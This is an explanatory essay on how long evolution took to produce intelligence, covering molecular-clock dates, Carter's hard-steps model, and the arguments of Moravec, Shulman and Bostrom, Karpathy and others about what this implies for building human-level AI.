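# Was Intelligence Hard for Evolution to Find, and What Does Its Slow Emergence Imply for Machine Intelligence?

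## How evolution searches and when intelligence appeared

Life has existed on Earth for about four billion years, but the only species that does mathematics or builds machines has existed for about 300,000. This history interests AI researchers because it is the only known case of a process producing human intelligence from nothing. Some writers infer that because evolution did this without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, can probably produce human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. But evolution took four billion years, and it is not obvious how much that should count against the inference. The answer depends partly on how natural selection arrives at new designs and on which traits appeared when.

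### Natural selection as a search

Members of a species differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more surviving offspring than others. Where all of this holds, those variants become more common over the generations, without anyone choosing them. Computer scientists describe this process as a search. The solution space is the set of all possible designs, here all the brains that some genome could build. Mutation produces new designs, sex mixes existing ones, and each birth is a trial. A design passes the fitness test if its carriers survive and breed. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* describes random mutation as exploring nearby improvements, with large populations and many generations to do it in. Evolution will therefore rarely reach an excellent design if every path to it passes through several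 worse ones.

The word "search" is misleading in one respect, because evolution has no target. Intelligence affects selection only by changing how many offspring an organism leaves. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect that number.

A small example gives a feel for the speeds involved. Take a million beetles, whose number stays steady because each leaves one surviving offspring on average, and suppose for simplicity that they reproduce without sex. One beetle hatches with a mutation that improves its memory for places where it has found food. The better memory costs some energy, but even after that cost its carriers leave 1 per cent more surviving offspring than other beetles do. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation. It starts at one to a million, and carriers make up half the population after

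t = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations.

For most of that time, the variant is too rare for a biologist to notice. After 700 generations, only about a thousand of the million beetles have the better memory. With an advantage of 10 per cent, the variant spreads to half the population in 145 generations, and with an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it takes about 13,800.

These calculations assume that the first carrier's line survives. Usually it doesn't, since a bird may eat even a beetle with a good memory. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that in a large population, a new variant with a small advantage *s* escapes this early bad luck with a probability of about 2*s*. With a 1 per cent advantage, the mutation dies out about 98 times in 100 and has to arise fifty times on average before it becomes established. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, it has to arise five hundred times.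 A smaller advantage therefore means both a longer wait for a mutation that survives and a slower spread afterwards.

Even small improvements spread quickly relative to the history of life. In beetles that breed once a year, a 0.1 per cent improvement would reach half the population in under 14,000 years and nearly all of it in about 28,000. A thousand such improvements, spreading strictly one after another, would take 28 million years, or less than 1 per cent of the history of life, not counting the waits for the right mutations. Slow spreading alone therefore cannot explain the delay. Either greater cleverness seldom brought a net advantage, or the mutations that would have produced it were very rarely available, or other things had to happen first.

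### The dates

Fossils show that a group existed by a certain time, but the group is always older than its oldest fossil. To estimate when it originated, biologists use molecular clocks. They count the differences between the genes of living species and convert them into years using a few fossils of known age. The results depend a good deal on which fossils they choose and how they assume the rate of genetic change varies.

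Estimates of when life began depend heavily on the evidence and method used. Earth formed a little over 4.5 billion years ago. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, finds only tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old, and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago. Molecular clocks give earlier dates. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, date the last ancestor that all living cells share to about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range from 4.33 to 4.09. They reconstruct it with some 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, living among other microbes, so life must be older still. But the collision that formed the Moon would have sterilised the planet, and Westall cites a new estimate that puts it as late as 4.36 billion years ago, which would leave life very little time to start.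 *The evolution and spread of sulfur cycling enzymes* reports that three clock models with the same fossils gave 3.93, 4.05 and 4.48 billion years for the same ancestor. With a more permissive choice of fossils, the clocks returned ages greater than Earth's. The figure of 4.2 billion is reasonable for calculations, but its second digit is uncertain.

For well over a billion years after that, all cells were small and simple, like those of bacteria. Complex cells, or eukaryotes, have a nucleus and internal compartments, and they make up every animal and plant. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, find that these cells evolved in stages. The internal skeleton and the nucleus began to evolve about 3.0 billion years ago. Mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, were free-living bacteria before they joined around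 2.2 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* gives nearly the same age, 1.775 billion years, but the estimate rises to about 2.05 billion if one disputed fossil really is a red alga.

Experts disagree by up to 200 million years about when animals originated. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) puts their origin between 600 and 590 million years ago, while *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) puts it between 800 and 700 million. Carlisle and colleagues rely on two Chinese fossil beds, about 600 and 590 million years old, which preserve delicate organisms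 but no definite animals. They infer that the animal groups in question had probably not yet evolved. Lole Durbin and colleagues examined a Mongolian deposit with preservation and microfossils like those of the younger Chinese bed. It also contains no definite animals, yet it formed between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. This considerably weakens the inference that animals missing from the younger Chinese bed had not yet evolved. Chemical traces in rocks more than 635 million years old, which many attribute to sponges, also favour the earlier origin, though Carlisle and colleagues doubt this evidence.

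Neurons came somewhat later than animals. Sponges have none. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, the neurons of jellyfish and their relatives almost certainly share an origin with those of insects and humans, so the common ancestor of these groups already had them. Carlisle and colleagues date that ancestor to about 580 to 587 million years ago, while molecular clock analyses by Lole Durbin and colleagues give central estimates of 709 to 745 million. *Charnia*, a frond-shaped creature from 574 million years ago, is among the oldest certain animal fossils and seems to have had neither nerves nor muscles. The first nervous systems were diffuse nets. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a centralised nervous system, with a ganglion or a brain, probably first arose in the common ancestor of worms, insects, octopuses and vertebrates, since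 all these groups have one.

From here on, the dates come mostly from fossils. The first mammals appeared a little over 200 million years ago; Shulman's figure of 280 million fits their reptile-like forerunners better. *Archaeopteryx*, the usual candidate for the oldest bird, lived about 150 million years ago. The human and chimpanzee lines split six or seven million years ago by most estimates, though some are earlier. The oldest fossils that researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old.

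| What appeared | Millions of years ago | Share of life's history since then | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 4,200 or earlier (abundant in rocks from 3,500) | 100% | Moody and colleagues; Westall |
| Complex cells (last common ancestor) | 1,800–1,670 | 40–43% | Kay and colleagues |
| Animals | 800–590 | 14–19% | Lole Durbin and colleagues; Carlisle and colleagues |
| Neurons | 745–580 | 14–18% | the same two studies |
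| Mammals | just over 200 | about 5% | fossils |
| Birds | about 150 | about 4% | fossils |
| Primates | 85–55 | 1.3–2% | Shulman |
| Separate human line | 7–6 | about 0.15% | fossils and genes |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 0.3 | 0.007% | fossils |

The shares are based on life being 4.2 billion years old. Starting instead at 3.5 billion years ago, where the rock evidence is abundant, would make each later share a fifth larger, which changes little.

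Evolution ran for some 3.5 billion years before the first neurons appeared. Humans took another 600 to 750 million years, and their lineage has been separate from that of chimpanzees for only about a hundredth of that time. Most of the delay before intelligence therefore came before there were animals, and an explanation of why brains took so long to become intelligent covers less than a fifth of the record.

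### What "hard" can mean

Calling intelligence hard to evolve can mean four things. The first is that it took a long time. The second is that it took many trials, counted in births rather than years. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. The low end cannot be right if bacteria count, because the same paper gives a figure of at least 4 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today. Very few of those births tested a brain of any kind. About 10^19 insects are alive today, and before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people. The third meaning is that intelligence has a low probability per planet, so that only a few of a great many planets like the early Earth would ever produce it. The fourth is that the solution is complicated, with many parts that have to work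 together.

An invented case shows that a trait can be complicated and appear late without being hard for evolution to find. A hundred thousand planets each have a million snails, which could evolve a compass, an organ that senses magnetic fields. For the first three billion years, none of the planets has a magnetic field. Then the fields appear and last for 100,000 snail generations. The compass has forty parts, but each part improves a snail's sense of direction a little by itself, and on 99 planets in 100 the snails evolve the whole organ before the field fades. The compass took three billion years to appear, but on any one planet it was almost certain to evolve and needed at most 10^11 births, not counting those before the field appeared, when a compass would have been useless.

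Suppose instead that the compass needs only two mutations, with everything else unchanged. Each mutation is fatal without the other, so both must occur in the same birth. If each occurs in one birth in 10^8, both occur together in one birth in 10^16. With 10^11 births per planet, the compass would evolve on about one of the hundred thousand planets. Success is extremely rare even though the solution is very simple. On the planet where it evolves, the compass might appear in the first year of the magnetic field, after far fewer births than the forty-part compass needed.

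Which case applies matters to an engineer, because someone who can make a magnet need not wait three billion years for one, and someone who understands the two mutations can make both at once. Shulman and Bostrom call it "Hard Intelligence" when only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence, because workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path of improvement leads to them. This definition combines two separate things, a low probability per planet and a claim about the solution space. They may well go together for intelligence, but the low probability could also come from an earlier step unrelated to brains.

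### Two readings of the delay

The late arrival of intelligence may be a sign that it was hard for evolution to find. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, uses a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, in which the evolution of humans required a few transitions so improbable that most planets never complete them. On the rare planet that does, the last of several such transitions tends to come late, and humans did arrive more than three-quarters of the way through the period in which Earth can support complex life. If the step to intelligence was one of these transitions, good designs for it may be scarce among all possible designs, and engineers may also find them hard to discover. Alternatively, the delay may mostly reflect selection pressures and conditions on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better brains can use more energy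 and slow down growth, that animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning, and that much of selection acted on unrelated traits such as defences against parasites. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that for most of its history Earth's surface could not have supported humans at all. Intelligence would then have evolved late even if good designs were plentiful, because evolution seldom selected for it and Earth was long unfit for it. Engineers who tested mainly for intelligence might find a good design quickly.

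## The argument from evolution's success to machine intelligence

AI researchers drew encouragement from evolution long before anyone examined the inference closely. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) attributed several years of disappointing progress in AI to slow computers. He estimated that they were about a million times too slow to match an intelligent nervous system, and he thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. Faster computers would still need the right programs, but he took evolution as evidence that intelligence is easier to construct than people assumed. Octopuses and mammals had become intelligent separately, starting from a common ancestor with little more than a primitive net of nerves.

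Moravec also suggested how a blind process could get so far. The number of ways to combine parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has 40 parts and each could have any of ten forms, a designer who tries every combination faces 10^40 trials. Perfecting the parts in eight groups of five would take only 10^5 trials per group, or 800,000 in all. Evolution reduced the number of trials in a similar way by building molecules first, then cells, then organs and whole animals. The shortcut works only where testing one group shows whether that group is good, and the result will usually be less efficient than the best possible design. But engineers can use it too, so Moravec thought evolution and technology work under much the same limits.

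He drew the conclusion in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from the same year that he revised in 1978. He wrote that if a device is too difficult for our technology to design and build, we should not expect to find it in nature, and that if we do find something in nature, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. The first claim was false when he wrote it, since no laboratory in 1978 could build a bacterium from raw chemicals. The second may well be true, but we can't infer from it how long the design would take.

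Moravec's best-known comparison is with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Early builders such as Samuel Langley, with his steam-powered aircraft, struggled because their engines gave too little power for their weight. With enough power even a crude design will fly, and builders can then learn from its faults. Within a few decades of the first successes, aircraft had far surpassed birds. Moravec expected AI to develop the same way, with computing power as the equivalent of engine power.

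Evolution's success is good evidence that something is possible but poor evidence of when engineers will build it. People watched birds for thousands of years without learning to fly, so they could not have inferred much about the date from the existence of birds. Engines were a better guide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a critic who objects that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and that engineers might have to breed flying machines the same way. They didn't have to, and the essay's data support forecasting flight from the moment when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. Still, Moravec chose flight as his example after engineers had achieved it. He could not have chosen the self-reproducing cell, because they had not built one. Whether machines have surpassed birds also depends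 on the measure. An airliner cannot land on a branch, and AI Impacts (2020), which compares engineered flight with the evolved kind, lists turning, hovering and landing among the many things one could measure.

The essay drew immediate criticism. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned set of notes probably by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, grants that the shortest path to AI may include a million-fold increase in computing power. But the writer sees no guarantee that existing ideas would be adequate even with a billion times the power, and he suspects that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He also remarks that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower levels of life, perhaps before there was sex.

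That last remark supports Moravec's argument, because an engineer doesn't need to repeat those years. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued along these lines in 2008. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he accepted that reproducing all of evolution's computation was far out of reach, but pointed out that nervous systems are less than a billion years old and that engineers could get through the relevant part much faster. They could also reward intelligence directly, using a graded series of tests. Eric Baum had argued in 2004 that some of evolution's earlier work matters too, because the way genomes are organised may make useful changes easier to find.

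In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and if evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Anyone who thinks that a mind needs more than physical processes will reject the first premise. For everyone else, the difficulty is the second, which moves directly from what evolution did to what engineers can probably do soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument as a common reason for thinking that general AI is feasible.

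### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's second premise leaves open how engineers would do it. They might use any method whatever, or they might run something like evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom turn each possibility into a separate argument and spell out what it assumes. Their argument from problem difficulty leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
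3. If it was not hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long.

Engineers will therefore probably produce human-level AI before too long. This rests on the claim that the space of possible algorithms includes some that produce human-level intelligence on hardware people could afford, and that finding one of them is not too difficult.

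Nobody in the debate disputes the first premise, but the second is much less secure. Human intelligence counts as "not hard" here if most planets with life go on to produce it. Its appearance on Earth does not establish this, because it may have arisen here by luck. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth premise, but it assumes that people keep trying to build intelligent machines. A treaty or a run of bankruptcies could stop them even if such a machine were feasible.

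The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on copying evolution's method. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate programs and scores each one with a fitness function, a test the programmer chooses. It discards the low scorers, makes slightly altered copies and mixtures of the rest, and repeats the cycle for as many generations as computing power allows. The argument keeps the first two premises above and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, on a human timescale, as much selection as nature did on the way to human intelligence. If so, engineers could expect results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

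This version of the argument has the advantage of not requiring a comparison between what evolution and engineers can do, because the engineers simply run evolution again. But this would take a great deal of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward simulation of all the relevant nervous systems would remain out of reach even after another century of steady improvement in computers. If intelligence arose on Earth by luck, engineers would have to simulate a great many planets.

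Engineers could leave out much of what evolution did, though. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve a cell's energy chemistry again, which may have taken up a large part of all the selection on Earth. Engineers could also avoid mutations that have always been lethal and use the fact that many mutations have similar effects, neither of which natural evolution does. And when a population gets stuck on a design that no small change will improve, a programmer can widen the search for a while.

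Shulman and Bostrom doubt that general intelligence can evolve only in a world as rich as the real one. If it did need such a world, a sceptic might argue, simulating one in full physical detail would be hopeless. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating the important steps might then take millions of years. But an environment that rewards abstract reasoning and problem solving should produce them more efficiently than a copy of the savannah, where fast reflexes and sharp eyes also count. That seems right, but it leaves open how much less computation a better environment would need. Shulman and Bostrom say that all the possible improvements together could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. Because this range is so wide, they fall back on the argument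 from problem difficulty, and therefore rely on its third premise.

### From evolution's difficulty to the engineer's

The third premise connects biology to engineering, and most people who find the evolutionary argument convincing probably rely on it without noticing. Its obvious support is that engineers search better than evolution does. Shulman lists theory, planning, foresight and non-random search as their advantages. An engineer can keep working on a design that does not function yet, whereas in nature every intermediate form has to survive and breed. Engineers can also reuse a part from one machine in an unrelated one, while a crow cannot acquire a useful gene from an octopus. They can also study animal nervous systems, which Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compares to peeking at the answers in the back of the book.

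Evolution had advantages too, beyond time and numbers. The physical world tested every animal in complete detail, without anyone having to build or run the tests. Evolution also needed no definition of intelligence, because animals that behaved stupidly in ways that mattered left fewer offspring. Engineers have to choose a score, and a program can often score well without having the ability they wanted.

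A simple formula helps to show what the bridging premise requires. Suppose that evolution needed *W* trials to find human intelligence, that engineers can run *r* trials a year, and that each of their trials achieves as much as *s* of evolution's. The search then takes them

T = W / (s × r) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that *W* is 10^20 and engineers can run a billion trials a year. They would finish within a century only if *s* were at least a billion. The evolutionary record can at best give an idea of *W*, and it contains no information about *s* because evolution involved no engineers.

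Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper bound on how hard a problem is, and expects the problem to be well below that bound for people if intelligent search is much faster than evolution. But the bound is firm only for someone who can run as many trials as evolution did. Anyone who can run only fewer trials needs an advantage that at least makes up for the difference, and Shulman allows that the speedup may vary from problem to problem.

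The relation between how hard a problem is for evolution and how hard it is for human engineers clearly varies. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution has also produced things that engineers can't. A mouse grows from a single cell, heals its own wounds and produces more mice, and no engineer has come close to making such a machine. The difficulty of these problems for evolution is therefore a poor predictor of which ones engineers would solve. *New report*, an announcement of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), calls the difficulties for evolution and for human engineers "almost certainly different" and treats the relation between them as an open problem.

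One could try to estimate the usual size of *s* from past cases. AI Impacts hopes to do roughly this by comparing evolution's solutions with those of engineers, to judge how future AI may perform relative to biological minds. But the comparison covers only problems that both have solved. It leaves out those that engineers have not solved, such as building a body that repairs itself, so it will tend to favor engineers.

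A supporter might respond that AI researchers are ingenious, have solved many problems that once looked impossible, and will probably solve this one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this optimism needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. It also makes the argument superfluous. If researchers are so good at finding new tricks, they can be expected to solve even problems that would be extremely difficult for blind evolution, so it no longer matters whether intelligence was one of them. In the formula, *s* is then so large that the search is short for any plausible *W*. Similarly, physicists expected a nuclear reactor to work because of theory and laboratory measurements, and finding an animal that had evolved one would have added little to their confidence.

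So evolution's success supports a forecast only if engineers' advantage over evolution is large, but not overwhelming, and roughly similar across problems. There is some reason to expect this for intelligence, because brains and computers both process information, which makes evolving a brain and building a computer more alike than growing a wing and riveting one. But the premise is no more than plausible for brains, and the examples above show how badly it can fail elsewhere.

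### Old abilities and recent ones

Moravec also used the evolutionary record to explain which abilities would be hard to build into machines. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he noted that a computer able to reason about a narrow technical subject at roughly human speed needed five hours to steer a robot cart across a room. He attributed this to animals having perfected their senses and muscles for a billion years and common sense for perhaps a million, whereas abstract thinking was a "parlor trick" that a few humans had learned in the last few thousand. In *Mind Children* (1988), he called deliberate reasoning the thinnest veneer of human thought.

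An ordinary computer in 1984 could add a million large numbers in a second, far more than any human can. Yet Moravec estimated that one hundred-millionth of a brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could do a thousand sums a second, so the whole brain could do 10^11, a hundred thousand times more than the computer. Humans are bad at sums because evolution never organised their neurons for arithmetic. It did organise a large part of the brain for seeing and moving, so at those tasks a computer has to compete with neurons working at full efficiency. By 1991, Moravec put average computers a million times ahead of people at arithmetic, about level with them at chess and theorem proving, and a million times behind at perception and movement. Carnegie Mellon University had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated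 and unreliable.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Starting his timeline at the first cells, he noted how late humans, farming and writing appeared, and inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about in them. But most of that timeline passed before neurons existed, so it was not spent evolving vision or walking. His inference also applies only to creatures that can already sense and move, so reasoning might be a small addition to an ape and still be very hard to build from nothing.

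Their ranking has held up well. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected computers to take over most work with information while construction, repair, cleaning and transport stayed in human hands. By late 2026, the best AI systems could solve research-level mathematics problems that specialists had written to defeat them, and some AI companies reported that their models wrote most of their new code. Robots had improved too, and driverless taxis carried passengers in several cities. But a household robot that could reliably cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen was still not an ordinary product. The forecasts that Moravec made in 1991 went wrong in the direction that his own theory would suggest:

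| Period | Moravec's forecast in 1991 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | General-purpose robots with the brain power of a reptile clean bathrooms and cook meals | Households mostly had single-purpose machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners |
| 2010–2020 | Robots learn from reward and punishment, like a small mammal | Common in research, rare in homes |
| 2020–2030 | Robots rehearse tasks in a simulated world and may be as smart as monkeys | Engineers often train robots in simulation, but the robots lack a monkey's dexterity |
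| 2030–2040 | Reasoning programs, by then superhuman, join up with robots | Very strong reasoning in mathematics and programming, mostly without a body |

The age of an ability explains this pattern less well than it seems to. Recognising objects by sight is hundreds of millions of years old, yet computers became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, well before they could do research-level mathematics. Language is recent and unique to humans, so on this theory it should have been easy for machines. But programs proved theorems in the 1950s, and it took until the 2020s for one to hold an ordinary conversation on almost any subject. Early programs also reasoned well only about problems that people had already stated in symbols.

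The supply of training material explains more of the record. The internet holds an enormous quantity of text, code and photographs, but nothing comparable about the forces in a cook's fingers. A computer can also check a proof or run a program in moments, and so give a learning system millions of corrections, while a robot has to wait for each physical action to play out. Coding offers some evidence for this. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents were very good at standard code, of which the internet has many examples, but kept misunderstanding an unusual project of his own. Both kinds of coding use the same evolutionarily recent ability, so the age of that ability doesn't explain the difference. The agents have improved a great deal since then, so his complaint is better evidence of how training material affects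 them than of what they can't do.

Evolution also proved a poor guide to the order in which to develop AI's abilities. Moravec thought the surest way to AI was to build mobile robots and add abilities in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them, because intelligent animals showed that a route of small steps existed. That route may well exist, but the most capable systems of 2026 were not developed that way. Moravec also did not foresee that they would be built with neural networks, which he listed in 1991 among the fads that produce a few simple demonstrations and then stall on real problems.

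### The objection that engineers are not repeating evolution

Karpathy distrusts the analogy for a more general reason. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he hesitates to take inspiration from animal brains because AI developers are not running the process that produced them. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, without learning by trial and error, because evolution built in most of the skill. A large language model starts with no such built-in skills. It learns through pre-training, in which it predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. Karpathy calls the resulting models "ghosts" rather than animals, meaning digital imitations of the people who wrote the text.

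The alignment researcher Quintin Pope points out that evolution affects an animal's thoughts only indirectly. It selects genomes, a genome sets up a brain that can learn, and the learning then shapes what the animal thinks and does. AI training directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, parameter by parameter, which makes it more like a human childhood than like the evolution of humans. Pope concludes that human learning is much better evidence than human evolution about whether AI systems will acquire the goals their makers intend. This difference between evolution and training is equally relevant to forecasts of how long the search for AI will take.

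The analogy partly holds. Patel suggested to Karpathy that evolution supplies a learning algorithm, since a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, whereas pre-training supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pre-training supplies both. Besides facts, a model acquires the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. A slow process has produced a fast learner, much as evolution did, so he calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", the version that is practical with current technology. The research itself also somewhat resembles evolution. For decades, researchers have tried network designs and training methods, kept those that worked and varied them, although most of these variations, unlike mutations, were made for a reason.

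The best reply to Karpathy and Pope is that one version of the evolutionary argument does not require the engineers' search to resemble evolution's. Shulman and Bostrom state that the evolution of human intelligence shows that genetic algorithms are one way to produce it, but does not show whether they are the only way or the easiest. The objection therefore seriously weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and any forecast that takes evolution's total computation as the amount engineers will need. The argument from problem difficulty survives because it concerns how hard good designs are to find by any method. But the less the engineers' search resembles evolution's, the less we can infer from evolution about how long that search will take, and the more the argument depends on the bridging premise.

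Human text makes the difference between evolution's task and that of engineers especially large. Evolution had no existing intelligence to copy, whereas a language model learns from the writing of billions of people. This is a good reason to think that engineers have the easier task, but it also means that their success would do little to show that evolution's task was easy. Similarly, a student who copies a proof from the blackboard has not shown that it was easy to discover, even if she later uses it to prove new theorems.

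Shulman distinguishes evidence about how good people are at solving AI problems from evidence about how many problems remain and how hard they are. When Moravec wrote in 1976, the first kind was thin and discouraging, so evidence from octopus intelligence mattered a lot. Half a century later, forecasters can judge what AI will do in mathematics by looking at what it did last year. But the main evidence that a robot could have the manual skill of a competent cook is still that human cooks have it.

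## Whether greater intelligence pays for the animal that has it

The argument from problem difficulty also needs its second premise, that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The long delay before human intelligence appeared seems to count against that premise. The usual defence is that evolution took so long because greater intelligence seldom had a net benefit for the animal. The net benefit is the gain in surviving offspring from being cleverer, minus the loss from the extra energy, time and risk involved.

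### What a brain costs

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and a young child's uses a larger share. In an interview with Patel, Shulman weighs this energy use against what used to kill people. For most of history, infectious disease killed a large share of them, and more during famines. Energy that went to the brain could not go to the immune system, and someone who needed 20 per cent less food had a much better chance of surviving a famine. Hunters also needed muscle to throw a spear hard, however well they planned the hunt.

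Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, explain that a starving animal has to keep supplying its brain with energy, and that interrupting the supply generally does lasting harm. A vole that runs short of food only in February still has to feed its brain that month. The worst month can therefore limit brain size even if the rest of the year would support a much larger brain.

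Brains are also slow to become useful. In most mammals, the brain has almost finished growing by weaning, long before the rest of the body. The young animal then has to fuel a nearly adult-sized brain with a small body, while it has little experience of finding food and adults push it out of the best places. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that the young of most larger-brained birds and mammals could not collect enough energy alone. Their parents supply the rest through eggs, the womb, milk and food. Most fish, amphibians and reptiles provide little beyond the egg, and their brains are about a tenth the size of those of birds and mammals, relative to body size.

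An animal that spends longer learning runs a greater risk of dying before it breeds. Shulman imagines a small mammal or lizard with a 50 per cent chance of dying every few months, say three. If it matures at three months, half the young survive to breed. If it spends 30 months learning, only one in 1,024 does, and the survivors would have to leave 512 times as many offspring to compensate. The number of offspring each survivor needs grows exponentially with the length of childhood, but how fast it grows depends heavily on the death rate. In a species that loses only 3 per cent of its young each year, about a quarter would die during ten extra years of childhood. Long childhoods therefore make sense only for animals that are already fairly safe. Econlib (2005) quotes the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that hunter-gatherers could not possibly have recouped what they invested in their children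 if they had died at the rate of chimpanzees.

Larger brains bring benefits. Van Schaik and colleagues review studies in which larger-brained mammals and birds avoid predators better and survive more often when people introduce them to new areas. Larger-brained primates and birds also tend to find more new ways of getting food. Brains have tended to grow over evolutionary time, so selection clearly affected their size. But social carnivores face mental demands similar to those of monkeys and apes and still differ from them in brain size. Van Schaik and colleagues infer that some lineages cannot sustain brains that would be useful to them.

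Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* explains why a slightly larger brain should rarely bring a net gain. An animal can use a unit of energy for its brain or its immune system. If using it for immunity produced more offspring, selection would shift energy there until the two returns were about equal. In a species near this balance, slightly enlarging the brain brings almost no net gain, and the same is true of the liver or any other organ. This doesn't show that brains are of little use, and a change in the animal's way of life can shift the balance substantially.

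### Learned and hard-wired behaviour

An animal can benefit from cleverer behaviour without having to learn it. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Gwern Branwen describes intelligence as a search through many small programs for those that solve particular problems. Given enough time, evolution can encode any one of these programs in the genes. An animal born with the right behaviour doesn't need a large brain or days of learning, and it doesn't risk learning the wrong thing. Branwen therefore thinks that general learning is hard to evolve wherever the surroundings stay the same, lives are short or brains take especially many resources.

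An invented case shows how narrow the conditions for learning can be. A species of lizard eats red beetles and black beetles, and one of the two colours is poisonous. A hard-wired lizard avoids the poisonous colour from birth. A learner has to taste a few beetles first, and its mistakes and extra brain tissue cost it 3 per cent of its offspring. Every so often, the poison switches colour. The hard-wired lizards then leave 20 per cent fewer offspring for about 100 generations, until a mutation for the new rule has spread. If the switch comes every 10,000 generations, hard-wiring costs 0.2 per cent on average and beats learning easily. If it comes every 500 generations, hard-wiring costs 4 per cent on average, and learning wins. The two break even when the time between switches is

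T = 100 × 20% / 3% ≈ 670 generations.

More change isn't always better for learners, though. If the poisonous colour changed every day, yesterday's lesson would be useless. And if eating the wrong beetle caused only a mild stomach ache that reduced offspring by 1 per cent, learning would never make up for its own 3 per cent reduction.

Patel sums up Branwen's view as a "very tight line" between problems so important that evolution hard-wires the answer and problems not important enough to learn. Karpathy agreed, and added that evolution favours working things out during a lifetime only when an animal's surroundings are unpredictable.

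This explains why mayflies don't learn much, but it explains less well why human intelligence is so rare. Many other animals, such as rats, crows and monkeys, learn a great deal during their lives, so learning evidently benefits them, yet none of them has gone on to build machines. We still need to explain why even more learning ability did not give these animals a net benefit.

### Why few ways of life reward a larger brain

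Shulman's answer, which Patel also attributes to Branwen, is that an animal needs both a kind of brain that becomes more capable as it gets bigger and a niche, or way of life, in which each increase in capability brings more offspring. Patel suggests that birds have the right kind of brain but not the niche. Crows and ravens are very clever for the size of their brains, but he says that a bird with a bigger brain "would just collapse out of the air".

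That image exaggerates, because a crow could still fly with a brain twice as large. A crow weighs around half a kilogram and its brain roughly ten grams, so doubling the brain would add about 2 per cent to its weight. Flying would be harder, and the bird would need more food. Extra brain weight is a greater burden for a bird than for an ape, and a crow can do less with what it works out because it has no hands, but neither is an absolute barrier to greater intelligence.

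Whales and dolphins can carry very large brains, but Shulman points out that without hands they have fewer ways to benefit from intelligence. Karpathy adds that an animal in the sea could hardly discover fire. Humans had hands and lived on land, and cooking and hunting supplied energy for a larger brain.

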